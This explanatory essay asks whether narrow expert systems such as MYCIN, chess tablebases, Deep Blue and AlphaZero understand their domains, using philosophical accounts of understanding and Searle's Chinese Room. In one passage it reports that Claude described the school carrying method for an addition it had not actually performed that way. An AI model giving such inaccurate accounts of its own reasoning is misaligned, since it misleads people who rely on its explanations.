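# Do expert systems that outperform humans in one domain understand anything?

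## How narrow expert systems reach their answers

A narrow expert system is a program that performs at or above the level of human experts in one domain and does little outside it. Chess programs are the best-known example; others recommend drugs, read medical images or play Go. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program understands its domain or produces right answers without understanding it, for example by looking up stored answers. The disagreement is hard to settle without examining particular programs, because two programs with equally good answers may reach them in quite different ways.

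In the 1970s and 1980s, "expert system" meant a program that applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. In its wider sense, the term covers any program with expert performance in one domain, including both a chess engine that learned from its own games and a rule-based medical program.

### Rules: MYCIN

A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. Treatment often has to begin before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so the program had to work from partial evidence about which organisms were likely and which drugs would cover them. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes a version with 200 rules, and the number grew to almost 500 by 1978.

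The program worked backwards from the conclusion it needed to the facts that would support it, a procedure called backward chaining. Suppose a patient's blood culture has grown one unidentified organism. The consultation starts from a single goal rule: if some organism requires therapy, compile the drugs that may work against it and pick the best. The program has no record of whether the organism requires therapy, so it searches for rules that conclude something about this and finds one under which organisms associated with significant disease do. It has no record of significance either, so it turns to the five rules that bear on significance. Under one of them, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where a culture came from, so the program asks the physician. The answer, "blood", satisfies the rule, and the program uses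 the resulting conclusion to evaluate the rule about therapy.

Few of these inferences are certain, so each carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (definite). Under one rule, an organism that is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria, with strength 0.8. Shortliffe works through a case in which the stain has certainty 1.0, the rod shape 0.8 and aerobic growth 0.6. The premise gets the lowest of the three values, 0.6, which is multiplied by the rule's strength to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or below, the rule would not have applied.

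When two rules support the same conclusion with positive strengths X and Y, the program combines them as

Z = X + Y(1 − X).

With X = 0.48 and a second rule contributing Y = 0.5, the result is 0.74. Evidence accumulates, its order makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1. The numbers look like probabilities, and MYCIN's designers first tried to define them that way, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that they came to reject a purely probabilistic reading.

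After MYCIN identified the likely organisms, it used a separate drug rule for each. The rule for *Pseudomonas* lists colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin at 0.96, carbenicillin at 0.65 and sulfisoxazole at 0.64. Each figure is the probability that a *Pseudomonas* sample isolated at Stanford's hospital would respond to the drug in the laboratory. MYCIN replaced these figures with the patient's own test results where it had any, and took account of what the patient was already receiving. It also screened out drugs with contraindications and preferred a drug that covered several of the likely organisms.

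In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with physicians in a blinded test. A physician unacquainted with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries used as MYCIN's input. They could use any textbook and had no time limit. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated these prescriptions, MYCIN's, and the treatment each patient had actually received. The specialists did not know who had prescribed what, or that one prescriber was a program.

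| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which therapy missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | mean 55.5%, range 42.5–62.5% | mean 4.4, range 3–5 | 2 in total |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
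| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is weaker than showing that MYCIN beat the specialists, and they acknowledge that ten cases are few. It is fair to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists. Even the best prescriber satisfied the evaluators only two times in three, mainly because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. People had also done part of the work beforehand by preparing an orderly summary of each patient's case. The test measured the choice of drugs within a domain that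 MYCIN's rules covered, and the program had no everyday knowledge to use when the rules didn't apply.

### Stored tables: the endgame tablebase

A chess endgame tablebase is a file that holds the correct result of every possible position with a given small set of pieces. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate.

Suppose White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king. The program first lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks the checkmates. In one of these, the white king is on b6, the rook on h8 and the black king on b8. The rook gives check along the top row, and the white king guards the three squares below the black king. The program then works backward from the checkmates. If White can move straight into one, the position is a win in one, as when the rook in this example is on h1 instead and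 it is White's move. A position with Black to move is lost if every legal move leads to a win for White. With the black king on a8, the white king on b6 and the rook on h1, Black's only legal move is to b8, which leads to the win in one.

One move earlier, the white king is on c6 with White to move. White has no immediate checkmate but can move the king to b6 and reach the lost position just described, so the program records a win in two. The program repeats these passes until one marks nothing new, and every position still unmarked is a draw.

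Consulting the finished table takes almost no computation. A chess program looks up each position it can reach in one move and chooses the one with the quickest win or, if it is losing, the slowest loss. It plays these endings perfectly, which no grandmaster does. The entry for the position with the king on c6 gives the distance to mate but not the reason the king belongs on b6. Each added piece multiplies the size of the files, so tablebases cover only positions with a handful of pieces.

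### Tree search: Deep Blue

For the rest of the game, a chess program can use tree search, which examines possible moves, the replies to them and so on, and chooses the move with the best outcome found. A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side produces about 1.5 million lines, and the search has to stop long before the game ends. Where it stops, the program applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number by weighing features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

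A small tree of chess moves shows how search and evaluation work together. White has two candidate moves. Black has two replies to the first, and the evaluation function scores the resulting positions at +0.5 and −0.3 pawns from White's side. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the first move scores −0.3. The program then examines one reply to the second move and finds that it leads to −1.0. It can reject the second move without examining any other replies, because this one already makes the move worse for White than the first. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. It never changes which move the program chooses, and in a large tree it removes most of the work.

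IBM's Deep Blue did this on a 30-node parallel computer with 16 special-purpose chess chips per node. It examined 200 million positions per second on average, or about 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for a tournament move. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Human chess knowledge entered through the evaluation function. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, a sociological study of professional chess, describes how masters passed on what they knew about pieces, pawn structures and attack, and programmers translated it into rules for scoring positions. Much of what strong players know could not be translated because they could not put it into words. In his judgement, the engines of the time could outcalculate people without outsmarting them, excelling in chaotic positions but playing weakly in quiet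 ones that called for a long-term plan. His own material, 271 hours of tournament commentary, begins in 2013, so he relies on older literature for the Deep Blue era. But the division of labour he describes follows from Deep Blue's design, in which the designers supplied general standards for a good position and the search worked out which move led to one.

### Learned networks: AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

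Human experts had spent several decades refining the evaluation functions of the strongest chess programs, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero, which they built at DeepMind, used none of that work. It began with random moves and the rules of the game. According to the project's first report, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours.

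In place of a hand-written formula AlphaZero has a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical weights training adjusts. The network takes a position and returns two things. Its policy is a probability for each legal move, a first guess at which moves deserve attention. Its value is an estimate of how the game will end. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine on the same plan, shows the details. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe its search as one that spends more visits on moves with a high policy probability or a good predicted result. In its standard form, the search picks at each step the move with the highest

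Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P its policy probability, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant.

Suppose three moves are legal, with policy probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 16 visits, the search has tried the first move 12 times with an average value of 0, the second three times with an average of 0.2, and the third once with a value of −0.1. With c = 1.5, the scores are about 0.28, 0.65 and 0.20, so the next visit goes to the second move, although the policy gave the first a higher probability. The search follows that move and continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches a new position, then takes the network's value there and updates the averages along the path. If the three moves have received 20, 75 and 5 per cent of the visits after several hundred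 visits, the engine plays the second move.

The visit counts are also used to train the network. For every position in Leela's games against itself, training moves its policy towards the search's visit shares, here 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and its value towards the actual result of the game. The network thus learns to predict what a search would find without running one, and its better predictions improve the next search. This training takes far more games than any human plays in a lifetime. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero reached superhuman chess after about 20 million games, or four hours, and played about 44 million over the full nine hours of training.

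AlphaZero's generality lies mostly in its training procedure. The same design learned three games, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Within chess, though, the network has considerable skill even without search. Sandmann and colleagues let Leela's policy play on the website Lichess with no tree search, and it reached ratings between 2,099 and 2,306, depending on the time limit. That is the level of a strong club player on the site, but far below the complete engine.

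Anicker writes that no elite player could hope to win even one game against the strongest chess engines. Ratings are consistent with this, since engine lists put the leaders at roughly 3,600, while the best human is a little above 2,800. Under the Elo formula, a player who is d points weaker expects a score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game. A gap of 800 points gives about 0.01, equivalent to two draws and no wins in a hundred games. The gap is only nominal, however, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and grandmasters earn theirs against other people.

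### Lookup, correlation and generalisation

Lookup, in the strict sense, means returning an answer stored in advance for that exact input. The tablebase does only this. The other systems use some lookup. When MYCIN had identified an organism for certain, it fetched the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs from a table of bacteria, and Deep Blue had a book of opening moves. But MYCIN had no stored recommendation for any of the ten meningitis patients, and Deep Blue had no stored reply for most of the positions it faced against Kasparov.

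MYCIN stored rules rather than an answer for each case, so it differed from a lookup table in more than degree. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and a few hundred rules can produce a verdict on all of them because each rule contributes to many verdicts. The gap is even larger for AlphaZero, whose 44 million training games contain a few billion positions, while chess has more than 10^40. The network's weights might still behave like a compressed table, and testing this requires experiments on what happens inside chess networks.

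A system generalises when it answers correctly on cases it did not store or train on. MYCIN, Deep Blue and AlphaZero all generalise within their domains. The term hardly applies to a chess tablebase, because it stores every position in its range and returns nothing for a position with even one piece more than it covers.

The difference between correlation and causal dependence matters in judging whether a system generalises for good reasons or bad ones. Two things correlate if they tend to occur together in the cases observed, while one depends causally on the other if changing the second would change the first. MYCIN's figure of 0.96 for gentamicin against *Pseudomonas* records a correlation at one hospital in one period. The rule does not include the drug's effect on the bacterium, which is what makes the drug work, so somebody had to change the number by hand when resistance spread.

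A shortcut is a correlation that gives right answers on familiar cases without reflecting what makes them right. For example, a chess program might learn to move its rook to the top row whenever the enemy king is there. With the white king on b6 and the black king on b8, this move is checkmate. If the white king is on b5 instead, the program makes the same move, but the black king can escape to the seventh row. A tree search detects the difference because it generates the escaping moves, but a trained network might not. Its training rewards any regularity that predicts the visit counts and the result, so a shortcut that held throughout 44 million games would have been rewarded as much as the real reason.

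## What a system would need in order to understand something

A chess network that habitually moves its rook to the top row will often play the same checkmating move as one that accounts for the king's escape squares. Whether only the second network understands the checkmate depends partly on what "understand" means, and people who argue about machines often don't define it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes many of these disputes more to differing assumptions about what understanding requires than to disagreement about the facts.

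Philosophers usually separate understanding from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can know it is raining just by opening their eyes, even if they know very little else about rain. Understanding seems harder to acquire, and its objects have many connected parts. Someone can learn from a tablebase that a position is a win in two and have no idea why. To understand the win, they would have to see how it depends on where the pieces stand. Philosophers mostly agree on this much, but they disagree about what "seeing" the connections involves and whether a machine could do it.

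### The system and the target

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) set out the main options for what understanding requires, without choosing between them. They start from the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it is supposed to understand. People often leave both S and T vague.

"Does AlphaZero understand chess?" could be about several systems. The system might be the general design, in which case the answer has to hold for every network trained this way. It might be one trained network with fixed weights, either alone or with resources it uses as it runs, such as an endgame tablebase or a tree search. It might even be an engine and the grandmaster who prepares openings with it, since a pair can understand something that neither member understands alone. The choice matters in practice because a chess network plays much better with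 a tree search than without one.

A claim that a system understands must also specify what it understands. For MYCIN, that might be the choice of drugs for meningitis, or it might be the disease itself, including how the infection harms the brain and why delay is dangerous. The specialists' ratings of MYCIN's prescriptions bear directly on the choice of drugs but are much weaker evidence of whether the program understood the disease.

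### Two predictors of falling distance

The main example in Chen and colleagues is a pair of imaginary programs that receive a time in seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances for a limited set of times. EQUATION computes

d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION can be less accurate at times for which LOOK-UP has a real measurement. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

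Two imaginary scientists disagree about these results. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the scores as indirect evidence of understanding and favours EQUATION, because its formula captures something about how falling works that the table at best leaves implicit. They agree on every fact about the two programs, so repeating the test would not settle their disagreement. Imagined systems that answer by rote, such as John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's machine, raise the same problem.

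### Understanding as ability

On an ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to do the right things with it, such as make predictions or solve problems. Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning lies in its use leads to an account of this kind, on which a person who uses "bottle" appropriately in different contexts understands the word, whatever is in their head. Most testing of AI systems also fits the ability-based account, since researchers credit a system with understanding language or images when it scores well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

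A supporter of this account can distinguish the ability from the test, whereas Dr Benchmark relies on the score alone. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks both programs about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² and returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing. EQUATION's ability extends to times that nobody has measured, which is a reason to rank it higher despite its lower score.

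The main objection is that many different abilities could produce the same finite set of results. If EQUATION does well on steel balls dropped from a roof, it may be able to predict falling objects in general or only dense objects over short distances. Testers could find out by trying a feather, but only if they thought of it. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) addresses part of this problem by fixing the range of questions in advance. The system must reach a passing grade over that range and avoid ridiculous answers, though it may get some questions wrong or admit that it does not know. When the range is too large to test in full, testers draw a random sample and calculate how confident they can be in the result.

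If a chess program makes no ridiculous move in 300 randomly drawn positions, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of ridiculous moves is below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the probability of seeing none in 300 positions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This calculation does not depend on the number of possible positions, which in chess exceeds 10^40. However, a rate of 1 per cent would produce at least one ridiculous move in about a third of games in which the program makes 40 moves. The result also applies only to positions drawn in the same way. A sample from grandmaster games is weak evidence about how the program would handle positions that an opponent has chosen to confuse it.

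### Understanding as an internal model

On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, usually an internal model. This is a state whose structure matches that of its target and which the system uses to produce its answers. EQUATION has a very simple one, in which distance depends on time and gravity much as it does in the world. LOOK-UP's entries also follow the quadratic pattern, apart from the effects of air, but no part of the program uses that pattern. Dr Decode can therefore prefer EQUATION even where both programs give identical answers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) develops an account of this kind for neural networks.

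One objection is that a system might have the right model but fail to use it well. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Requiring the system to use its model well excludes such cases but also makes performance part of the definition, so the account is no longer only about what is inside the system.

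Researchers have not agreed on which internal properties matter for understanding, and their methods for detecting such properties work only under limited conditions. Anyone can read EQUATION's formula in its code, but AlphaZero's network has no line of code about checkmate, so an experimenter has to infer from the network's numerical activity whether it represents checkmate.

Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) combines the two accounts. It concerns large language models, which it describes as collections of parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. On its definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates internal machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the domain, and that machinery controls the output. The paper distinguishes the depth of understanding, meaning how accurate and general the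 machinery is, from its hold, meaning how reliably it governs what the system does. A chess network's understanding of mating patterns would be deep but have a weak hold if the network had an accurate model of them and still played badly because a cruder mechanism often overrode it.

### Causal history and conscious experience

Some philosophers add a requirement about where a model or an ability came from. An image classifier's label "class 949", for example, refers to strawberries because people assigned it to photographs of strawberries in the training data. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. The program has never met a second, very similar Alex, but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we want to say that it understands only the Alex it met, the difference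 must lie in its history.

The example also shows a weakness in the requirement. The program would respond to either patient in the same way, so its history seems to determine which patient its understanding is about without improving that understanding. History also doesn't clearly favour EQUATION over LOOK-UP. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to falling objects, although only to the drops that someone measured. The requirement is easy to meet for games, because when the target is a virtual world, the relevant contact is with that world. AlphaZero had plenty of contact with chess in its 44 million training games. MYCIN never examined a patient itself, but its rules came from physicians who had examined patients.

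Other philosophers think that understanding requires conscious experience, at least for some things. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl has not yet felt it, not that she doesn't know the word. Understanding another person's grief may also depend on knowing what grief feels like. Experience seems less important for understanding falling objects or chess, though some philosophers think that conscious imagination deepens understanding even of physical facts. For example, many people know that the Sun is more than a million times the size of the Earth but appreciate it better when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

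Experience is a difficult requirement to apply because there is no widely accepted way to measure it. People's feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide to whether they understand. Experience might also be only a means of acquiring understanding. Perhaps a person has to have been in love to form an accurate model of love, but understanding love consists in having that model. The requirement gives no obvious reason to rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP, since nobody supposes that either program feels anything.

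### Storing cases, capturing a regularity and answering "what if"

The test at 2.5 seconds separates a program that stores cases from one that has captured a regularity. The philosopher James Woodward proposes a more demanding standard. In his view, a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed if the conditions had been different. He says such an explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions. Woodward (1997) uses the example of a derivation of an electric field's strength, which also gives the strength the field would have under other conditions.

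Suppose we ask how far an object would fall in 2 seconds on the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s². EQUATION can compute ½ × 1.62 × 2² and return 3.2 metres, but only if it can change the value of g. Now suppose a third program, CURVE, uses d = 4.9t², which its programmer got by fitting a curve to measurements made on Earth. Because 4.9 is half of 9.8, CURVE and EQUATION give the same answer for every fall on Earth, and we couldn't distinguish them by testing them there. But CURVE has no separate variable for gravity, so it returns 19.6 metres for the Moon as well.

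| Program | 2 s on Earth | 2.5 s on Earth | 2 s on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP | about 19.6 m | no answer | about 19.6 m (wrong) |
| CURVE, d = 4.9t² | 19.6 m | 30.6 m | 19.6 m (wrong) |
| EQUATION, with g adjustable | 19.6 m | 30.6 m | 3.2 m |

CURVE generalises well as long as gravity stays the same. EQUATION also represents gravity, which the regularity depends on, so it still works when gravity changes. But someone has to give it the Moon's value of g, and it cannot work out how air affects a feather's fall because it has no term for air. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) connects the depth of an explanation with the range of changes under which its generalisation continues to hold. By this measure, Newton's law of gravitation is deeper than EQUATION because it gives the Moon's g, 1.62 m/s², from the Moon's mass and radius.

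The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. At the level of association, we ask what to expect after observing something. At the level of intervention, we ask what will happen if we do something. At the level of counterfactuals, we ask how a past event would have turned out if one condition had been different.

In chess, an association that predicts results well can be a poor guide to intervention. A program that studies grandmaster games may find that players who give up their queen usually win. This pattern helps predict the result once a grandmaster has given up a queen. But grandmasters do this mainly when they have seen that it works, so a program that gave up its own queen to raise its chances would usually lose. AlphaZero had some protection against this mistake because it learned from the results of games in which it chose the moves itself.

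If a ball thrown straight down on Earth fell 35.6 metres in 2.5 seconds, a counterfactual question would be how far the same throw would have sent it on the Moon in that time. Ignoring air resistance, a dropped ball would have fallen 30.6 metres on Earth, so the other 5 metres came from a throw at 2 metres per second. On the Moon, the throw would still have contributed 5 metres and gravity another 5.1, for a total of 10.1. Answering the question requires using what happened to work out how fast this ball was thrown, then changing the gravity and making a new prediction. EQUATION can't do this as it stands, because it applies only to objects that start at rest.

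Counterfactual questions are easier to answer in chess than in most domains. Both players can see the whole board, so an engine can go back to an earlier position, try a different move and search from there. The only hidden fact is how this particular opponent would have replied. Much more is hidden in medicine, so to say whether a patient would have recovered without gentamicin, a physician has to estimate from the course of the illness how strong the patient's own defences were. MYCIN's rules lead from findings to organisms and from organisms to drugs, and can't be used to answer that question.

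### Understanding as compression

A short formula can replace any number of table entries, and some philosophers think this is the important difference between EQUATION and LOOK-UP. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. Usefulness depends on the context. For example, the fonts in a logic textbook don't matter to someone examining a logic student.

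Wilkenfeld's example of a failure to understand is a fellow student who memorised a long proof word for word to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest. Memorising something doesn't rule out understanding it. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he also understands multiplication, because he can derive the same answers by repeated addition. By analogy, an engine that consults a tablebase could still understand endgames if it could also work out the moves without one.

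To measure compression, he uses a principle from statistics called minimum description length. The aim is to minimise

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of a description of a general hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the description that the data still need once the hypothesis is known. For a version of LOOK-UP with a thousand entries, H could be EQUATION's formula, and the remaining description would list the small corrections for air resistance. Together they could be much shorter than the table.

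The principle also discourages overfitting, in which a hypothesis follows the random errors in the data. Wilkenfeld considers 22 scattered data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A curve with terms up to the tenth power can pass closer to these points, but it will usually predict new ones worse. He accepts that a person who wanted to understand only those 22 points would do better with the more complicated curve, though the quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world.

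Queloz and Beckmann describe a neural network that switched from storing cases to using a compact procedure. Researchers trained it on modular addition, in which the count starts again after reaching a fixed number. At first the network seemed only to memorise its training sums. After further training, it could also answer most sums it had never seen, and its internal structure had become simpler. Later analysis showed that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added the angles. A clock face works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 plus 6 is 240 plus 180 degrees, which is once around the dial and on to 2. The network was small and the task artificial, but its compression and its success on new cases developed together, as one would expect from Wilkenfeld's account.

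Wilkenfeld wrote his definition for people, and extending it to machines creates a problem. Programmers compress tablebase files to save disk space, and nobody thinks the smaller file understands chess better. Wilkenfeld can set aside this kind of compression for people because they don't store proofs as patterns of symbols, but computers do. A better reply uses his remark that real understanding requires applying what one has to new cases. A compressed tablebase returns only the entries in the original file, whereas EQUATION gives answers that were never in any table.

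### Giving and following explanations

The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities to work with explanations. For example, rook to h8 is checkmate because the white king on b6 guards the escape squares. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer the checkmate from the white king's position, and can give the reason when told that the move is mate. They can also do the same in similar cases, such as explaining why the move is only a check when the white king is on b5.

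A chess engine meets part of this standard, because it gives the right verdict in both positions. But it outputs a move and a number, and it cannot follow someone else's explanation. On a strict reading of Hills, chess engines would therefore not understand why their moves work, however well they play. The same reading would count against strong human players, who cannot put much of what they know into words.

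A language model can have some of the abilities on Hills's list without the others. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated that the total was about 92, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then paired "out" with "soft" as a rhyme. A fluent explanation is therefore weaker evidence of the related abilities in a language model than in a person.

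### Evidence for understanding and what constitutes it

A test score may be evidence of understanding in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The fever is a condition of the body, and a faulty thermometer does not change it. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in successful performance, though one test gives only a sample of it. On a model-based account, understanding is something inside the system, and the score is always indirect evidence of it.

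The difference is easy to miss in people because their abilities tend to go together. A law graduate who does well on the bar exam has usually studied cases and can apply the law to new ones, so the score is good evidence of abilities the exam doesn't test. GPT-4 has scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but Chen and colleagues point out that it has no experience of legal practice and may lack the ability to generalise that the exam measures in humans. The same score therefore supports a weaker conclusion about GPT-4, unless independent evidence shows that these abilities go together in the machine too.

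A system can perform well by relying on a shortcut. In an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, reported by Queloz and Beckmann, the language model GPT-2 learned to sort film reviews reliably into positive and negative. But actors' names influenced its verdicts, because some names appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Replacing a name with one from the opposite group often reversed the verdict.

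A system's failures can also be interpreted in more than one way. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some of its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to make detours. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. They traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's position, which failed on unusual routes.

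Someone who holds a model-based account can argue that the detour test was misleading and that the network did understand the layout of Manhattan. Someone who holds an ability-based account can reply that understanding a city's streets includes coping with detours, which the network could not do. They can use the discovery of the map to identify what needs repair, but it doesn't change their conclusion. Under Queloz and Beckmann's combined definition, the network understands ordinary routes but not the detours on which it loses track of its position.

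Evidence about how a program works internally can matter even to someone who cares only about performance. If a physician has an unusual patient, a program's score of 95 per cent on past cases is of limited help, because she needs to know whether this patient resembles the cases the program gets right. That may depend on the disease she is trying to identify. Evidence that the program tracks how diseases produce symptoms would give her a better reason to trust it with this patient, although she would still want to know that it performs well.

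The table shows what a supporter of each account or requirement would look for in a chess engine.

| Account or requirement | What to look for in a chess engine |
|---|---|
| Ability | Good moves in positions unlike those in its training, including positions chosen to confuse it |
| Internal model | States that match the relations between the pieces, and that change the engine's move when an experimenter alters them |
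| Causal history | Contact with chess during training, through self-play or records of games |
| Conscious experience | Subjective experience, for which no accepted test exists |
| What-if questions | The right change of verdict when someone moves a piece or alters a rule |
| Compression | A compact set of principles that yields good moves in new positions |
| Explanation | The ability to say why a move works, to follow someone else's reason and to apply it to a similar position |

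## The view that expert systems understand nothing

The philosopher John Searle thought that no chess program had ever understood a move it made, and that stronger play would not change this. He first made the argument about language. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) applied it to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories.

In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they had a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the claim that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it. He doesn't object to "weak AI",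 which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for passing other symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

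The argument has three premises:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such rules for Chinese, give perfect answers and still not understand Chinese.
3. If following the rules were enough for understanding, this person would understand Chinese.

Following the rules is therefore not enough for understanding. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) generalizes the argument, claiming that programs have only syntax (rules about the form of symbols), that minds have semantics (meanings), and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *The New York Review of Books* that all three premises are false when read in the way the argument requires.

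The premise about programs can be challenged because a running program is a physical process as well as a list of rules, with one state of a machine causing the next. Searle accepts this, but he thinks the program's only causal power is to produce the next arrangement of symbols. Any others belong to the particular machine, and the same program could run on a machine that lacks them, even a system of water pipes.

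Searle concludes that nothing understands just because it runs a certain program. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, and in 1990 he allowed that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might one day think too. To conclude that a particular computer understands nothing, he therefore also has to assume that the rest of the machine does not supply what the program lacks. He supports this by comparing understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular biochemistry. He sees no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet.

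The comparison between simulated understanding and a simulated storm is weaker than the thought experiment. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer, so we would first need to know whether understanding is more like a storm or a calculation. Nobody has yet identified the causal powers that let a brain understand and that a computer supposedly lacks.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

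Many of Searle's critics reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that this whole system may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same reply in a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, pointing out that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

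Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Some critics respond that he then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because through the English one the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only gives him rules for which squiggle follows which. He also thinks the reply would imply that a stomach understands, which nobody believes, because a stomach also processes information at some level of description.

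An older example seems to weaken the first part of this answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the "paper machine" for chess that Alan Turing wrote about in 1948, a list of simple instructions that a person could carry out without knowing how to play chess. Suppose a better set of instructions can beat a strong club player. Someone who memorises them may still blunder when choosing his own moves, yet win when he follows the instructions. His weakness at chess does not show that the instructions are weak. Similarly, the fact that the man in the Chinese room knows no Chinese may not show that the system lacks understanding.

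Searle could accept this about winning games but deny it about understanding. He complains that his critics credit the system with understanding only because its answers are right, which is the inference he disputes. This complaint is fair against anyone who insists that the room must understand Chinese, but weaker against someone who says only that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it.

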